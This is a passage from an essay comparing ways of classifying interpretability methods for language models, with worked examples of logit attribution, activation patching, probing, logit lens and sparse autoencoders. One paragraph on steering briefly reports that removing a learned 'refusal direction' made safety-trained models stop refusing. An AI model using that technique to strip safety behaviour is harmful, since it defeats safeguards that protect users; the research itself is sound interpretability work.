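Luo and Specia's local and global classes overlap because the local class depends on how many predictions an explanation covers, while the global class depends on what part of the model it describes. They define global analysis as understanding the knowledge or linguistic properties encoded in a model's activations, so a study of how the activations produce one particular answer meets both definitions.

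Causal tracing, which they classify as global, is run on one prompt at a time. It is a form of activation patching with three runs. The model first answers a factual question normally, then answers it with the input corrupted, and then answers the corrupted version again with one original activation restored. If the correct answer comes back, that activation was important. Researchers had to average over many prompts to find that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers matter most, at the last token of the subject's name.

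Luo and Specia put the uses of explanations in a separate branch, which makes sense because both local and global methods can be useful. The editing method ROME uses causal tracing to decide which feed-forward matrix to change so that the model states a different fact. Another team trained probes to find attention heads that distinguish true from false statements, using as few as 40 examples, and then shifted the activations of those heads towards truthfulness. StreamingLLM came from local analysis instead. Its developers noticed that attention heads give a lot of weight to the first few tokens of a text. Keeping those tokens in memory along with the most recent ones lets a model process text of unlimited length without further training.

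### A circuit for one task

The best-known circuit in a language model is hard to place in this scheme. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one person gives something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Luo and Specia present this work as a prominent example of global analysis.

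The circuit describes how GPT-2 small handles one kind of sentence, but not how it does other things, such as continuing news stories and recipes. Even for that one kind of sentence, Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward blocks mostly unexplained, although the model fails when all of those after the first layer are removed.

The circuit isn't an explanation of one particular prediction either. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates and measured the circuit's average performance. The full model's logit for the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one. When they knocked out everything outside the circuit, this difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. It could do much better or worse on any given sentence.

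A small change in wording can also produce a sentence that the explanation does not cover. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They had used the circuit to predict this weakness, so it is of some use beyond the templates. But they say they do not fully understand what the heads do in these cases.

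### Scope as a matter of degree

A defender of the scheme could reply that local and global are two ends of a scale, with the circuit somewhere in between. Textbooks already include intermediate cases. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar calls a global method "regional" when an analyst applies it to a subset of the data. *Dimensions of Interpretability*, a set of slides from the LMU Munich course, gives an example where a model's average prediction over the day hides two patterns. Predictions peak in the morning and evening on working days, but only once, in the late morning, on other days. One curve for each kind of day shows both patterns without the clutter of a curve for every day. The slides recommend regional explanations when local ones fall into natural groups, but note that finding the groups automatically is hard.

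Researchers have studied circuits at several points on this scale. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers drew graphs of the computation on individual prompts. In *Query Circuits* (2025), Wu and Barez also looked for the circuit behind a single answer. They call such circuits local, and circuits for a whole task global. On multiple-choice exam questions, a circuit with 1.3% of the model's connections could recover about 60% of the model's performance on average.

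*Scope of Interpretability* suggests that local explanations can be more accurate than global ones because a model may behave more simply around a single case. But a circuit for a whole task can be more accurate than circuits for single sentences. Wu and Barez applied a standard method to GPT-2 small and the task with two names, allowing 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Circuits for single sentences recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one circuit for the whole task recovered about 65%. They think this is partly because importance scores for a single sentence are noisy, and averaging over many sentences removes much of the noise.

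Averaging can also hide real differences. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence that three models completed correctly in this task, and found that the task had no single circuit. The circuits varied with sentence structure and fell into a few groups. The Munich slides recommend regional explanations in this situation.

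In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how well circuits carry over between variants of the same task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people or whether the sentence was active or passive. Using three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tried it on related variants.

| Result of swapping circuits between two variants | Pairs |
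|---|---|
| Both circuits still worked | 43 |
| Only one still worked | 86 |
| Neither still worked | 7 |

For the task with two names in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs worked in both directions. The test is strict because Rai and colleagues count any loss larger than sampling noise as a failure. Some of the failures may therefore be minor, but others were large. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is the score with the whole circuit disabled.

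Rai and colleagues also showed that a circuit can score well without describing a single mechanism. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions scored 0.12 on addition. But when they mixed the two tasks in one dataset, the standard method returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Almost all of its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits. To avoid such mixtures, they propose grouping examples by which connections matter before looking for circuits. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, since the model may still use different mechanisms for examples with similar scores.

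The units of analysis also affect scope. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks and five models. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task and kept the units that appeared in at least a chosen share of those circuits. When the units were attention heads and feed-forward blocks and the share was half, the shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. However, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more when the units were scored differently. Those circuits seem to consist of units that the model uses for many tasks. When the units were single neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's, but the shared circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit. Researchers would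 call both kinds task circuits, but the first is too broad to explain the task and the second is too narrow.

Scope is therefore a matter of degree, which is a reason against dividing all methods into two classes. It would be more informative to state which inputs researchers used to find an explanation and which they tested it on. A second scale would describe how much of the model the explanation covers. Molnar's earlier edition has a "modular level" category for how one part of a model affects predictions in general. The research on feed-forward blocks as memories belongs there, since it describes a small part of the model but applies to many inputs.

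### The three types of transformer

*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, June 2025) bases its top-level classes on the model's architecture rather than on scope. In September 2025, a larger team (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues) released a longer survey with almost the same title and the same three classes.

| Type | Examples | Which tokens each token can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | BERT, RoBERTa | All tokens in the text |
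| Decoder-only | GPT-4, LLaMA-2 | Itself and earlier tokens |
| Encoder-decoder | T5, BART | Input tokens: the whole input. Output tokens: the output so far and the whole input |

Types of transformer differ in which positions an attention head can use. An encoder-only model learns by filling in hidden words from the context on both sides, so when it reads "not good", the vector for "not" can contain information about "good". A decoder-only model learns by predicting the next token, so its vector for "not" cannot contain information about "good", which comes later.

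An encoder-decoder model has one network, the encoder, that reads the input and another, the decoder, that writes the output. The decoder has ordinary attention heads, which attend to the output so far, and cross-attention heads, which attend to the input. When such a model translates "The cat sleeps" into French, a cross-attention head can give most of its weight to "cat" as the decoder writes "chat". For an input of 10 tokens and an output of 5, a head in the encoder has 100 weights, an ordinary head in the decoder has 15, and a cross-attention head has 50.

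### Which methods go with which type

Both surveys assign the same classes of methods to each type:

| Type | Classes of methods |
|---|---|
| Encoder-only | Input attribution, probing with a trained classifier, probing without one, attention |
| Decoder-only | Input attribution, in-context learning, chain of thought, mechanistic interpretability |
| Encoder-decoder | Input attribution, probing with a trained classifier, attention, self-explanation |

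Palikhe and colleagues argue that encoder-only models suit attribution and probing because context from both sides gives each token a stable and informative vector. One method of probing without a classifier hides a word, then also hides a second word, and measures how much the first word's vector changes. Researchers can use these changes to reconstruct the sentence's grammatical structure. For decoder-only models, they argue that writing from left to right suits chain of thought, and that information flowing in one direction is easier to trace. Self-explanation here means training a model such as T5 to write an explanation after its answer.

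Some methods depend on the type of attention. Progressive Inference, for instance, explains decoder-only models that classify text. Since each token's vector depends only on the text so far, one run of the model can give a prediction after every token. In the invented example with "not good", the probability of a positive review was 0.40 after "not" and 0.20 after "not good", so "good" gets a score of −0.20. This takes little compute, but it considers the words in only one order. The Shapley value for "good", which averages over both orders, was +0.10. The method would not work in the same way on an encoder-only model, where the vector for "not" already contains information about "good".

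Cross-attention also needs its own methods. Juraska and Walker used cross-attention to check whether a model that turns data into text had left anything out. They found that heads in the lowest layer follow the input token that matches the word the model has just written, while heads in higher layers shift towards what it is about to write. Cao and Wang studied models that summarise articles, and hid the less important parts of each article from some of the cross-attention heads. The summaries improved most when they hid these parts from 15 of the 16 heads in the top layer.

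The September survey's lists for encoder-only and decoder-only models look much like Zhao and colleagues' scheme. It lists attribution, probing and attention for encoder-only models, as Zhao and colleagues did for fine-tuned models. For decoder-only models it lists in-context learning and chain of thought, as they did for prompted models. Its examples of in-context learning are the flipped-label experiments by Wei and colleagues and a study that uses saliency maps to compare the effects of flipped labels and other changes to the prompt. The main difference is mechanistic interpretability, which Zhao and colleagues placed with fine-tuning.

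### What changed between June and September

The two surveys by Palikhe and colleagues classify the scope of some methods differently. In June they labelled ACDC, an algorithm that automatically searches for task circuits, as local, but in September they labelled it global. They also relabelled Cao and Wang's work on summaries from local to global. Neither label suits a task circuit, which may explain why they reclassified ACDC.

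The September survey also adds a chapter on evaluation, which divides the measures into those of plausibility (whether people find an explanation reasonable) and those of faithfulness. This division doesn't depend on the three types of transformer. Most of the measures apply to any explanation that scores or selects words, whatever model it came from.

At the same time, the main table lost two columns that would help a reader choose a method. One gave an application for each method, such as detecting fake news or repairing code. The other showed whether the method needs access to the model's internals, which is close to the textbook distinction between model-specific and model-agnostic methods.

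### Does the type help people choose a method?

One purpose of sorting methods by type of transformer is to help people choose a method. In September, Palikhe and colleagues wrote that the scheme offers "practical guidance for selecting and developing methods suited to different model families". One clear advantage over sorting by local and global scope is that an engineer who knows what model they are using will rarely be unsure of its type.

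However, the type of transformer rules out very few methods. LIME is model-agnostic, so it works on all three types. Probing requires only activations. Neither survey lists it for decoder-only models, but Luo and Specia describe probes for truthful attention heads that were trained on a model of that type. Activation patching requires only an activation to replace. Both surveys list mechanistic interpretability only for decoder-only models, but the September survey describes research on BART and T5 in which changing the internal vectors changed the text predictably. An encoder also processes text layer by layer, so researchers can trace information through it, even if there are more paths to check.

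Even the questions that researchers study with cross-attention arise in decoder-only models, which lack it. Such a model can summarise an article given in its prompt, using its self-attention heads to connect the summary to the article. An analyst could examine the attention weights, but would have to interpret them differently, because each head divides its attention between the article and the summary written so far.

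The scheme gives little help to people who work with chatbots, because nearly all the models they use are decoder-only. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that decoder-only architectures "now dominate modern LLM design", and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that since ChatGPT the term "LLM" has mainly referred to these models. Each of Palikhe and colleagues' tables lists 24 methods, eight for each type of transformer. An engineer who followed the scheme to explain a chatbot would ignore 16 of them, including several that would work, and would still have to choose among eight as different as input attribution and ROME. Knowing whether the engineer can see the model's parameters, and whether they want to explain one answer or many, would narrow the choice much more.

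Decoder-only models may not stay dominant. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* that the field moved away from encoder-decoder models without rigorously comparing the two types. They trained both at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computation more efficiently during pretraining, but the encoder-decoder models improved with size at a comparable rate and performed surprisingly well.

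If several types of transformer remain in use, researchers will want to know whether they work differently inside, which requires applying the same method to each. *Decoding Partial Differential Equations* (2025) cites studies that have already compared architectures and found differences in how they handle pronouns and in the results of linguistic probes.

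## Which part of the model is being explained?

Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 primer focuses on decoder-only models. It divides methods by what an analyst wants to learn about the model's parts. Some locate whatever was responsible for a prediction, such as a word in the prompt, an attention head or a circuit. Others decode the information in the model's activations. A separate chapter lists the mechanisms researchers have found with these methods.

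| Chapter | Class | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Locating what is responsible | Input attribution | Gradients, LIME, SHAP, training data attribution |
| Locating what is responsible | Importance of components | Direct logit attribution, activation patching, path patching, circuit discovery |
| Decoding information | Probing | Classifiers trained on activations |
| Decoding information | Features as directions | Erasing and steering, sparse autoencoders |
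| Decoding information | Reading through the vocabulary | Logit lens, Patchscopes, texts that activate a neuron most |
| Known mechanisms | By component | Attention heads, feed-forward blocks, residual stream, combinations |

Suppose a model must determine which noun a French pronoun refers to. An analyst could locate the attention head that connects the pronoun to the noun. But to understand why the head picks that noun, they would also need to know whether the noun's vector contains its grammatical gender. Ferrando and colleagues argue that a full explanation of a prediction must identify both the components involved and the information contained in the model's vectors.

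### Dividing a logit among the components

The structure of a transformer makes it natural to explain a prediction component by component, because each logit is a sum of the components' contributions. Written out, the logits for the next token are

$$f(x)=x_nW_U+\sum_{l,h}\text{Attn}^{l,h}W_U+\sum_l\text{FFN}^{l}W_U.$$

Here $x_n$ is the starting vector of the last token, $\text{Attn}^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ at that position, and $\text{FFN}^{l}$ is the output of the layer's feed-forward block. $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Direct logit attribution takes one term of this sum. If component $c$ adds the vector $f^c(x)$, its contribution to the logit of token $w$ is

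$$A^{\text{DLA}}_{w\leftarrow c}=f^c(x)\,W_{U[:,w]},$$

where $W_{U[:,w]}$ is the column for that token.

An invented example, which ignores normalisation, shows how this works. A small model reads "The capital of France is" and has two heads in one layer, followed by a feed-forward block. The components contribute these amounts to the logits of "Paris" and "Rome":

| Component | Paris | Rome | Paris minus Rome |
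|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Head A | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Head B | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.7 |
| Feed-forward block | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| Total | **2.0** | **1.2** | **+0.8** |

The last column is the most useful because the softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount. A head that added 1.5 to every token's logit would therefore have no effect on the prediction. A lead of 0.8 makes "Paris" about 2.2 times as likely as "Rome". Head A contributes most to this lead, and head B reduces it.

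Analysts can divide the contributions further. A feed-forward block's output is a sum over its neurons, and a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so an analyst could check whether head A's 1.5 came mostly from the position of "France". In a real model, normalisation rescales the residual stream before the final multiplication, but the contributions still add up if the analyst treats the scaling factor from that run as a constant.

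Direct logit attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the logits, so it misses any influence that passes through other components. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, the heads that detect a repeated name matter because later heads use their output. Direct logit attribution would make these heads look unimportant.

### Replacing one activation

Activation patching can measure this indirect influence. The analyst runs the model on another prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is", and saves the output of head A. The analyst then runs the original prompt again, puts the saved output in place of head A's own, and lets the model finish the calculation. Ferrando and colleagues write the result as

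$$A^{\text{patch}}_{c}=\text{diff}\bigl(f(x),\,f(x\mid \text{do}(f^c(x)=\tilde h))\bigr),$$

where $\tilde h$ is the replacement and "do" means that the analyst sets the value by hand. The function diff can be any measure of how much the output changed, such as the change in the gap between two logits.

Suppose the replacement makes head A contribute 0.5 to "Paris" and 1.5 to "Rome". The feed-forward block comes later and reads the residual stream, so its output may change too. Here, its contributions change to 0.1 for "Paris" and 0.6 for "Rome".

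| Run | Paris | Rome | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 | |
| Head A replaced, feed-forward block held fixed | 1.0 | 2.2 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Head A replaced, feed-forward block responds | 0.5 | 2.7 | −2.2 | −3.0 |

The replacement has a direct effect of −2.0 and a total effect of −3.0. The remaining −1.0 passes through the feed-forward block. Ordinary activation patching gives the total effect because everything after the patch responds to it.

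Path patching measures each route separately. With a single head, and leaving out normalisation, a one-layer model's output is

$$f(x)=\text{Attn}\,W_U+\text{FFN}(\text{Attn}+x_n)\,W_U+x_nW_U.$$

The head's output goes both directly to the logits and into the feed-forward block, and the analyst can replace either copy without replacing the other. In the example, replacing only the copy that goes into the feed-forward block gives 1.5 for "Paris" and 1.7 for "Rome". The gap moves from +0.8 to −0.2, which accounts for the missing −1.0. Here the two separate effects add up exactly to the effect of replacing both copies, because the routes meet only in the final sum. In a deeper model, the routes can meet inside a later non-linear block, and then the separate effects may not add up to the combined effect.

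Analysts can replace an activation with the one from another prompt, an average over many prompts, a vector of zeros, or the activation the model produces after they add noise to its input. Zeros and noise can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a large effect may only show that the model handles strange activations badly.

The direction of the patch can also change the result. Analysts can put an activation from the altered prompt into the original run, or put one from the original prompt into the altered run, as in causal tracing. If two heads both supply the information that the country is France, replacing one head's output in the original run may have little effect because the other head still supplies it. Restoring either head's output in the altered run may be enough to bring "Paris" back.

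Analysts can also patch a single direction instead of a whole vector. If a head's output is (3, 1) on one prompt and (−2, 5) on another, and the property under study lies along the first axis, patching that direction from the second prompt into the first gives (−2, 1). Real features rarely lie along a single axis, so distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to learn directions that, when swapped, change the output as the analyst's hypothesis predicts.

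### From patches to circuits

To find a circuit, researchers have to measure the connections between components as well as the components themselves. ACDC tests each connection by removing it, and restores it if the output changes too much. Each test requires another run of the model, and even GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 connections.

Edge attribution patching approximates the effect of replacing activations, with less computation. It computes how quickly the output changes with each activation and multiplies this slope by the difference between the original and replacement values. Two forward passes and one backward pass give a score for every connection. Like plain gradients in input attribution, the approximation scores a connection at zero where the output has levelled off, even if the full replacement would change the answer. Ferrando and colleagues describe later versions that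 reduce such errors, including one that averages slopes along a line, as integrated gradients does.

They also list three limits of circuit analysis, one of which is the work of designing prompts and counterfactual data. The counterfactual prompt determines which components an analyst can find. Changing "France" to "Italy" in "The capital of France is" reveals components that carry information about the country. A head that encodes that the answer should be a capital city would do the same on both prompts, so patching it would have no effect. To find that head, the analyst would need a different counterfactual prompt, such as "The currency of France is".

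Another limit is that people still have to interpret the results, because a list of important components does not explain what each one does. To explain the name task, Wang and colleagues had to inspect where the heads attended and what they copied.

The remaining limit is self-repair, in which components respond to an intervention in ways that hide its effect. Suppose the feed-forward block in the example had responded to the patch by adding 1.4 to "Paris" and 0.1 to "Rome". The gap would be −0.4, so the total effect of replacing head A would be only −1.2, although its direct effect would still be −2.0. An analyst who measured only the total effect would underestimate how much head A contributed in the original run.

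Copy suppression heads are one cause of self-repair in GPT-2 small. These heads lower the score of a word that already appears in the text when earlier components strongly predict it. This stops the model from completing "All's fair in love and" with another "love". If an analyst removes a head that was promoting such a word, the suppression heads have less to suppress, so the word's score falls by less than expected.

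An engineer who correctly finds where a model retrieves a fact doesn't necessarily know where to change it. Ferrando and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues showing that better localisation does not always improve model editing, and that changes spread over other parts of the model can work about as well.

### Probes show presence, not use

The decoding half of the primer begins with probing. To test whether a layer represents sentiment, a researcher trains a classifier on the layer's activations for positive and negative sentences and measures its accuracy on new ones. If the classifier is linear, its weights define a direction in activation space, and an activation's position along that direction is the classifier's estimate of sentiment.

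High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the model uses it. A text's vector might reveal its sentiment because the text contains the word "wonderful", while the model's answer depends on something else.

Researchers can test for use by changing the activations. One approach is to erase the information so that no linear classifier can recover it, and then see whether the model does worse. When researchers erased information about parts of speech, the model became much worse at predicting text. Another approach is to move the activation $x$ along the probe's direction $u$:

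$$x' = x-\alpha u.$$

With a sentiment direction and a large enough $\alpha$, a model writes text with the opposite sentiment. Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal without training a probe, by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. When they removed that direction from every component's output, safety-trained models stopped refusing. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because changing the activation changed the behaviour.

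A probe also tests only the property that the researcher chose. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a transformer trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a representation of black and white pieces. Later work found that the model represented whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent, so the colours switched roles at every turn.

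### Reading activations through the vocabulary

The logit lens needs no training. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had skipped all the later layers. Applied to the capital-city example, it gives a prediction at each stage:

| Stage | Paris | Rome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the embedding | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| After both heads | 1.4 | 1.1 | +0.3 |
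| After the feed-forward block | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 |

These figures are running totals of the contributions in the earlier table. The primer classifies direct logit attribution as a way of locating what is responsible for a prediction and the logit lens as a way of decoding information, but both use the same matrix multiplication. Direct logit attribution applies it to what one component adds, and the logit lens applies it to the sum of everything added so far.

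The logit lens gives implausible results on some models, perhaps because their early layers represent information in a form that the final matrix cannot decode. The tuned lens corrects for this by applying a learned transformation to each layer's output before the multiplication. As with a probe, any improvement may come partly from the added training.

Patchscopes also spans the primer's categories. An analyst takes an activation from one prompt and patches it into a different prompt, which may be a request to describe the activation. The method uses activation patching to decode what the activation contains.

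Analysts also collect the texts that activate a neuron most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that the pattern they find can be an illusion, because texts that activate the same neuron more weakly may suggest a different meaning. GPT-4 wrote explanations for neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only a small minority predicted the neurons' activity well. Ferrando and colleagues report a later finding that the neurons had no causal influence over the concepts named in their explanations. Like a probe, an explanation can predict when a neuron is active without showing what the neuron does.

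### How sparse autoencoders separate features

Most neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This can work because only a few features are active in any one text.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those features. It takes an activation $z$ and calculates a strength for each of many learned features, most of which should be zero. It then adds up the features' directions, weighted by strength, to rebuild the activation:

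$$h(z)=\text{ReLU}\bigl((z-b_{\text{dec}})W_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \text{SAE}(z)=h(z)W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a feature's direction, and the two $b$ terms are learned offsets. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z)=\lVert z-\text{SAE}(z)\rVert_2^2+\alpha\lVert h(z)\rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises the sum of the feature strengths.

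A two-dimensional example shows how the penalty affects which features the autoencoder uses. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) for "France", (0, 1) for "Italy" and (0.71, 0.71) for "capital city", and the activation is (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can rebuild it exactly with "France" and "Italy" at 0.71 each, for a total strength of 1.42, or with "capital city" alone at a strength of 1. The penalty is lower for the second option, so the autoencoder uses "capital city". This will usually be right if features are rarely active together. But a text that mentioned France and Italy equally could produce the same activation, and the autoencoder would again use "capital city".

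The penalty also makes the active features too weak, because lowering every strength reduces the loss. Newer designs avoid this. A TopK autoencoder, for example, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features.

Researchers have found many features that people can interpret. Templeton and colleagues extracted millions of features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that activates on faulty code. They changed the model's behaviour by fixing features at chosen strengths. Researchers can also search for circuits made of features instead of neurons or heads.

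The reconstruction is never perfect, however. Ferrando and colleagues report that the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in one study and, in another, changed the next-token predictions much more than random noise did. Some circuit researchers therefore include the error as a separate part of the circuit, which keeps the calculation faithful but leaves the error unexplained.

### Tests against random baselines

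A good reconstruction does not prove that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, and nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check against. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

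| Autoencoder | Features recovered when all were equally frequent | Features recovered when frequencies varied |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

The three that recovered almost none of the equally frequent features still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. TopK's success shows the task was possible, so the other three had learned different directions that reconstructed the activations fairly well. When frequencies varied, as they do in real text, all four recovered almost only the most common features, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for signs of rare behaviour.

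Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders with 73,728 features each on real activations, mainly from Google's Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they trained partly random versions. In some, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values or close to them. In others, the encoder weights, which determine what activates each feature, stayed random.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
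|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features, scored automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success of targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Because these differences are so small, a high score on these measures is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. The small differences do not show that the features of trained autoencoders are random. In the version whose directions had to stay close to their starting values, the directions only needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to those values. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, but under this rule it can move far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Some of that version's success may therefore come from real learning.

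Other measures may do better. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations, using images with labelled concepts. Several scores based on matching features to the labels were much lower for the untrained and random versions, and one was almost zero. But the autoencoders were trained on CLIP, a vision model, and an untrained autoencoder is easier to tell apart from a trained one than Korznikov and colleagues' partly random versions are. The method also can't check features for concepts that nobody labelled.

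Korznikov and colleagues cite further problems from 2025, including poor results on practical tasks and features that change with the random starting point of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey, has separate sections on these unstable features, duplicate features and features that never activate. It also covers transcoders, which learn to reproduce what a feed-forward block does to its input, whereas an autoencoder only reconstructs an activation. Transcoders are better suited to studying circuits because an analyst can follow features through the block. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* used a version that spans several layers, so its graphs describe a replacement model that imitates the original. Researchers must therefore check that the original works the same way.

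### What researchers have found in each component

The primer follows the model's structure most closely in its chapter on mechanisms. The chapter covers attention heads, feed-forward blocks and the residual stream, then describes behaviour that involves several of them.

Some attention heads have simple roles. Certain heads always attend to the previous token, and others join the pieces of a word that the tokeniser has split. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". An induction head makes "Potter" more likely when "Harry" comes up again after an earlier "Harry Potter". It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which copies information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter". The induction head then attends to the position with that information.

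A head may have several roles, although such names can suggest only one. Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined the ten strongest features of each head in GPT-2 small and concluded that only about 10% of the heads specialised in a single task. Induction heads also write features unrelated to induction.

Researchers have found neurons in feed-forward blocks that respond to French text or Python code, and others that raise the scores of related words. Many neurons in early layers respond to a large number of short word sequences. Some attention heads and neurons seem to clear space in the residual stream by removing what earlier ones wrote.

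Factual recall involves several components. For the prompt "LeBron James plays the sport of", feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers add information about James at the last token of his name. Attention heads carry information about the requested relation, a sport, to the end of the prompt. Heads in later layers then extract "basketball". Chughtai and colleagues used direct logit attribution to show that some of these heads promote facts about James whatever the question is, while others promote sports for any subject, so both groups promote "basketball".

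Research on components also addresses the question behind the flipped-label experiments, whether a model follows its prompt or what it learned in pretraining. Yu and colleagues told models in a prompt that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital. Using direct logit attribution, they found some heads that favoured "London" and others that favoured "Warsaw". Strengthening either group shifted the answer toward the city it favoured. This explains more than an accuracy score can, because it shows the prompt and pretraining both influencing the answer in the same run.

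Ferrando and colleagues also report evidence that components keep their roles when engineers fine-tune a model, and that the model improves mainly because those components represent the relevant information better. If that holds widely, researchers can use the same methods before and after fine-tuning, which is another reason not to make fine-tuning the main division between methods.

### Sorting by the unit of analysis

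Mueller and colleagues object that the primer and similar surveys sort research by method, even when the methods work on the same units. In their own survey, they treat a model as a chain of causes from input to output, in which a mediator is any internal part that passes on some of the input's influence. They sort studies by the kind of mediator and then by how researchers search for it. The final version of the survey appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026.

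| Unit | Main strength | Main weakness | Usual search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole layer, or the output of its attention or feed-forward block | Few units to test | Too coarse to explain behaviour | Test them all, or train probes |
| Neurons and attention heads | Researchers can list them and test each one | Often have several unrelated roles | Test them all, or optimise |
| Directions and subspaces | Precise and easier to interpret | Infinitely many, and may not match the original model | Probes, sparse autoencoders, alignment search |

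The choice of unit affects what a researcher can learn. If a researcher replaces a whole layer's activations at every position with those from another prompt, the model will produce exactly the other prompt's output. Everything passes through the layer, so the researcher would learn nothing from this result about how the model works. Causal tracing avoids the problem by restoring activations at one position at a time.

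Smaller units make more specific explanations possible but are harder to search. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which take 144 runs to test one by one. If heads work in groups, a full search would have to cover $2^{144}$ possible groups, or about $2\times10^{43}$. Directions cannot be listed, so researchers have to learn them from data. A learned direction may predict a concept well even if the model does not use it.

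Probes, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search all carry this risk. The primer groups alignment search with methods for locating what is responsible for a model's behavior, and the other two with methods for decoding information. Mueller and colleagues group all three together, which makes the shared risk easier to see.

Mueller and colleagues judge units by how few of them an explanation needs, how widely it applies, how specific it is to the behaviour being explained, and how faithful it is to the model. These aims conflict. Li and Subramani found that task circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks were too broad, while those made of neurons were too narrow. If a survey listed both only as circuit discovery, readers would not see that the choice of unit caused this difference.

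The scheme does not require every study to intervene on its unit. Mueller and colleagues call sparse autoencoders correlational but include them because they supply directions that researchers can test by intervention. The scheme omits some methods that the primer covers, including training data attribution and LIME, which changes the input and has no internal unit. Studies of the same unit can also have different purposes. For example, researchers have studied attention heads to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences that contain two names, and also to make a model more truthful.

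The two surveys use "direct" and "total" for different quantities. In the primer, the words describe the effect of a component on the output, whereas Mueller and colleagues start from the effect of the input. To compare the two uses, suppose that changing "France" to "Italy" in the example also changes head B's contributions, to −0.5 for "Paris" and 0.6 for "Rome", and that the feed-forward block responds only to head A. "Rome" then leads by 2.6.

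| Intervention | Change in gap | Name in Ferrando and colleagues | Name in Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the whole prompt | −3.4 | – | Total effect |
| Replace head A's output and let later components respond | −3.0 | Total effect | Indirect effect |
| Replace head A's output only on its way to the logits | −2.0 | Direct effect | – |
| Change the prompt but keep head A's original output | −0.4 | – | Direct effect |

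A reader who found the term "direct effect" in one survey but used the other survey's definition would get −0.4 instead of −2.0, and might conclude that head A hardly mattered.

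## Can explanations be sorted by the research question they answer?

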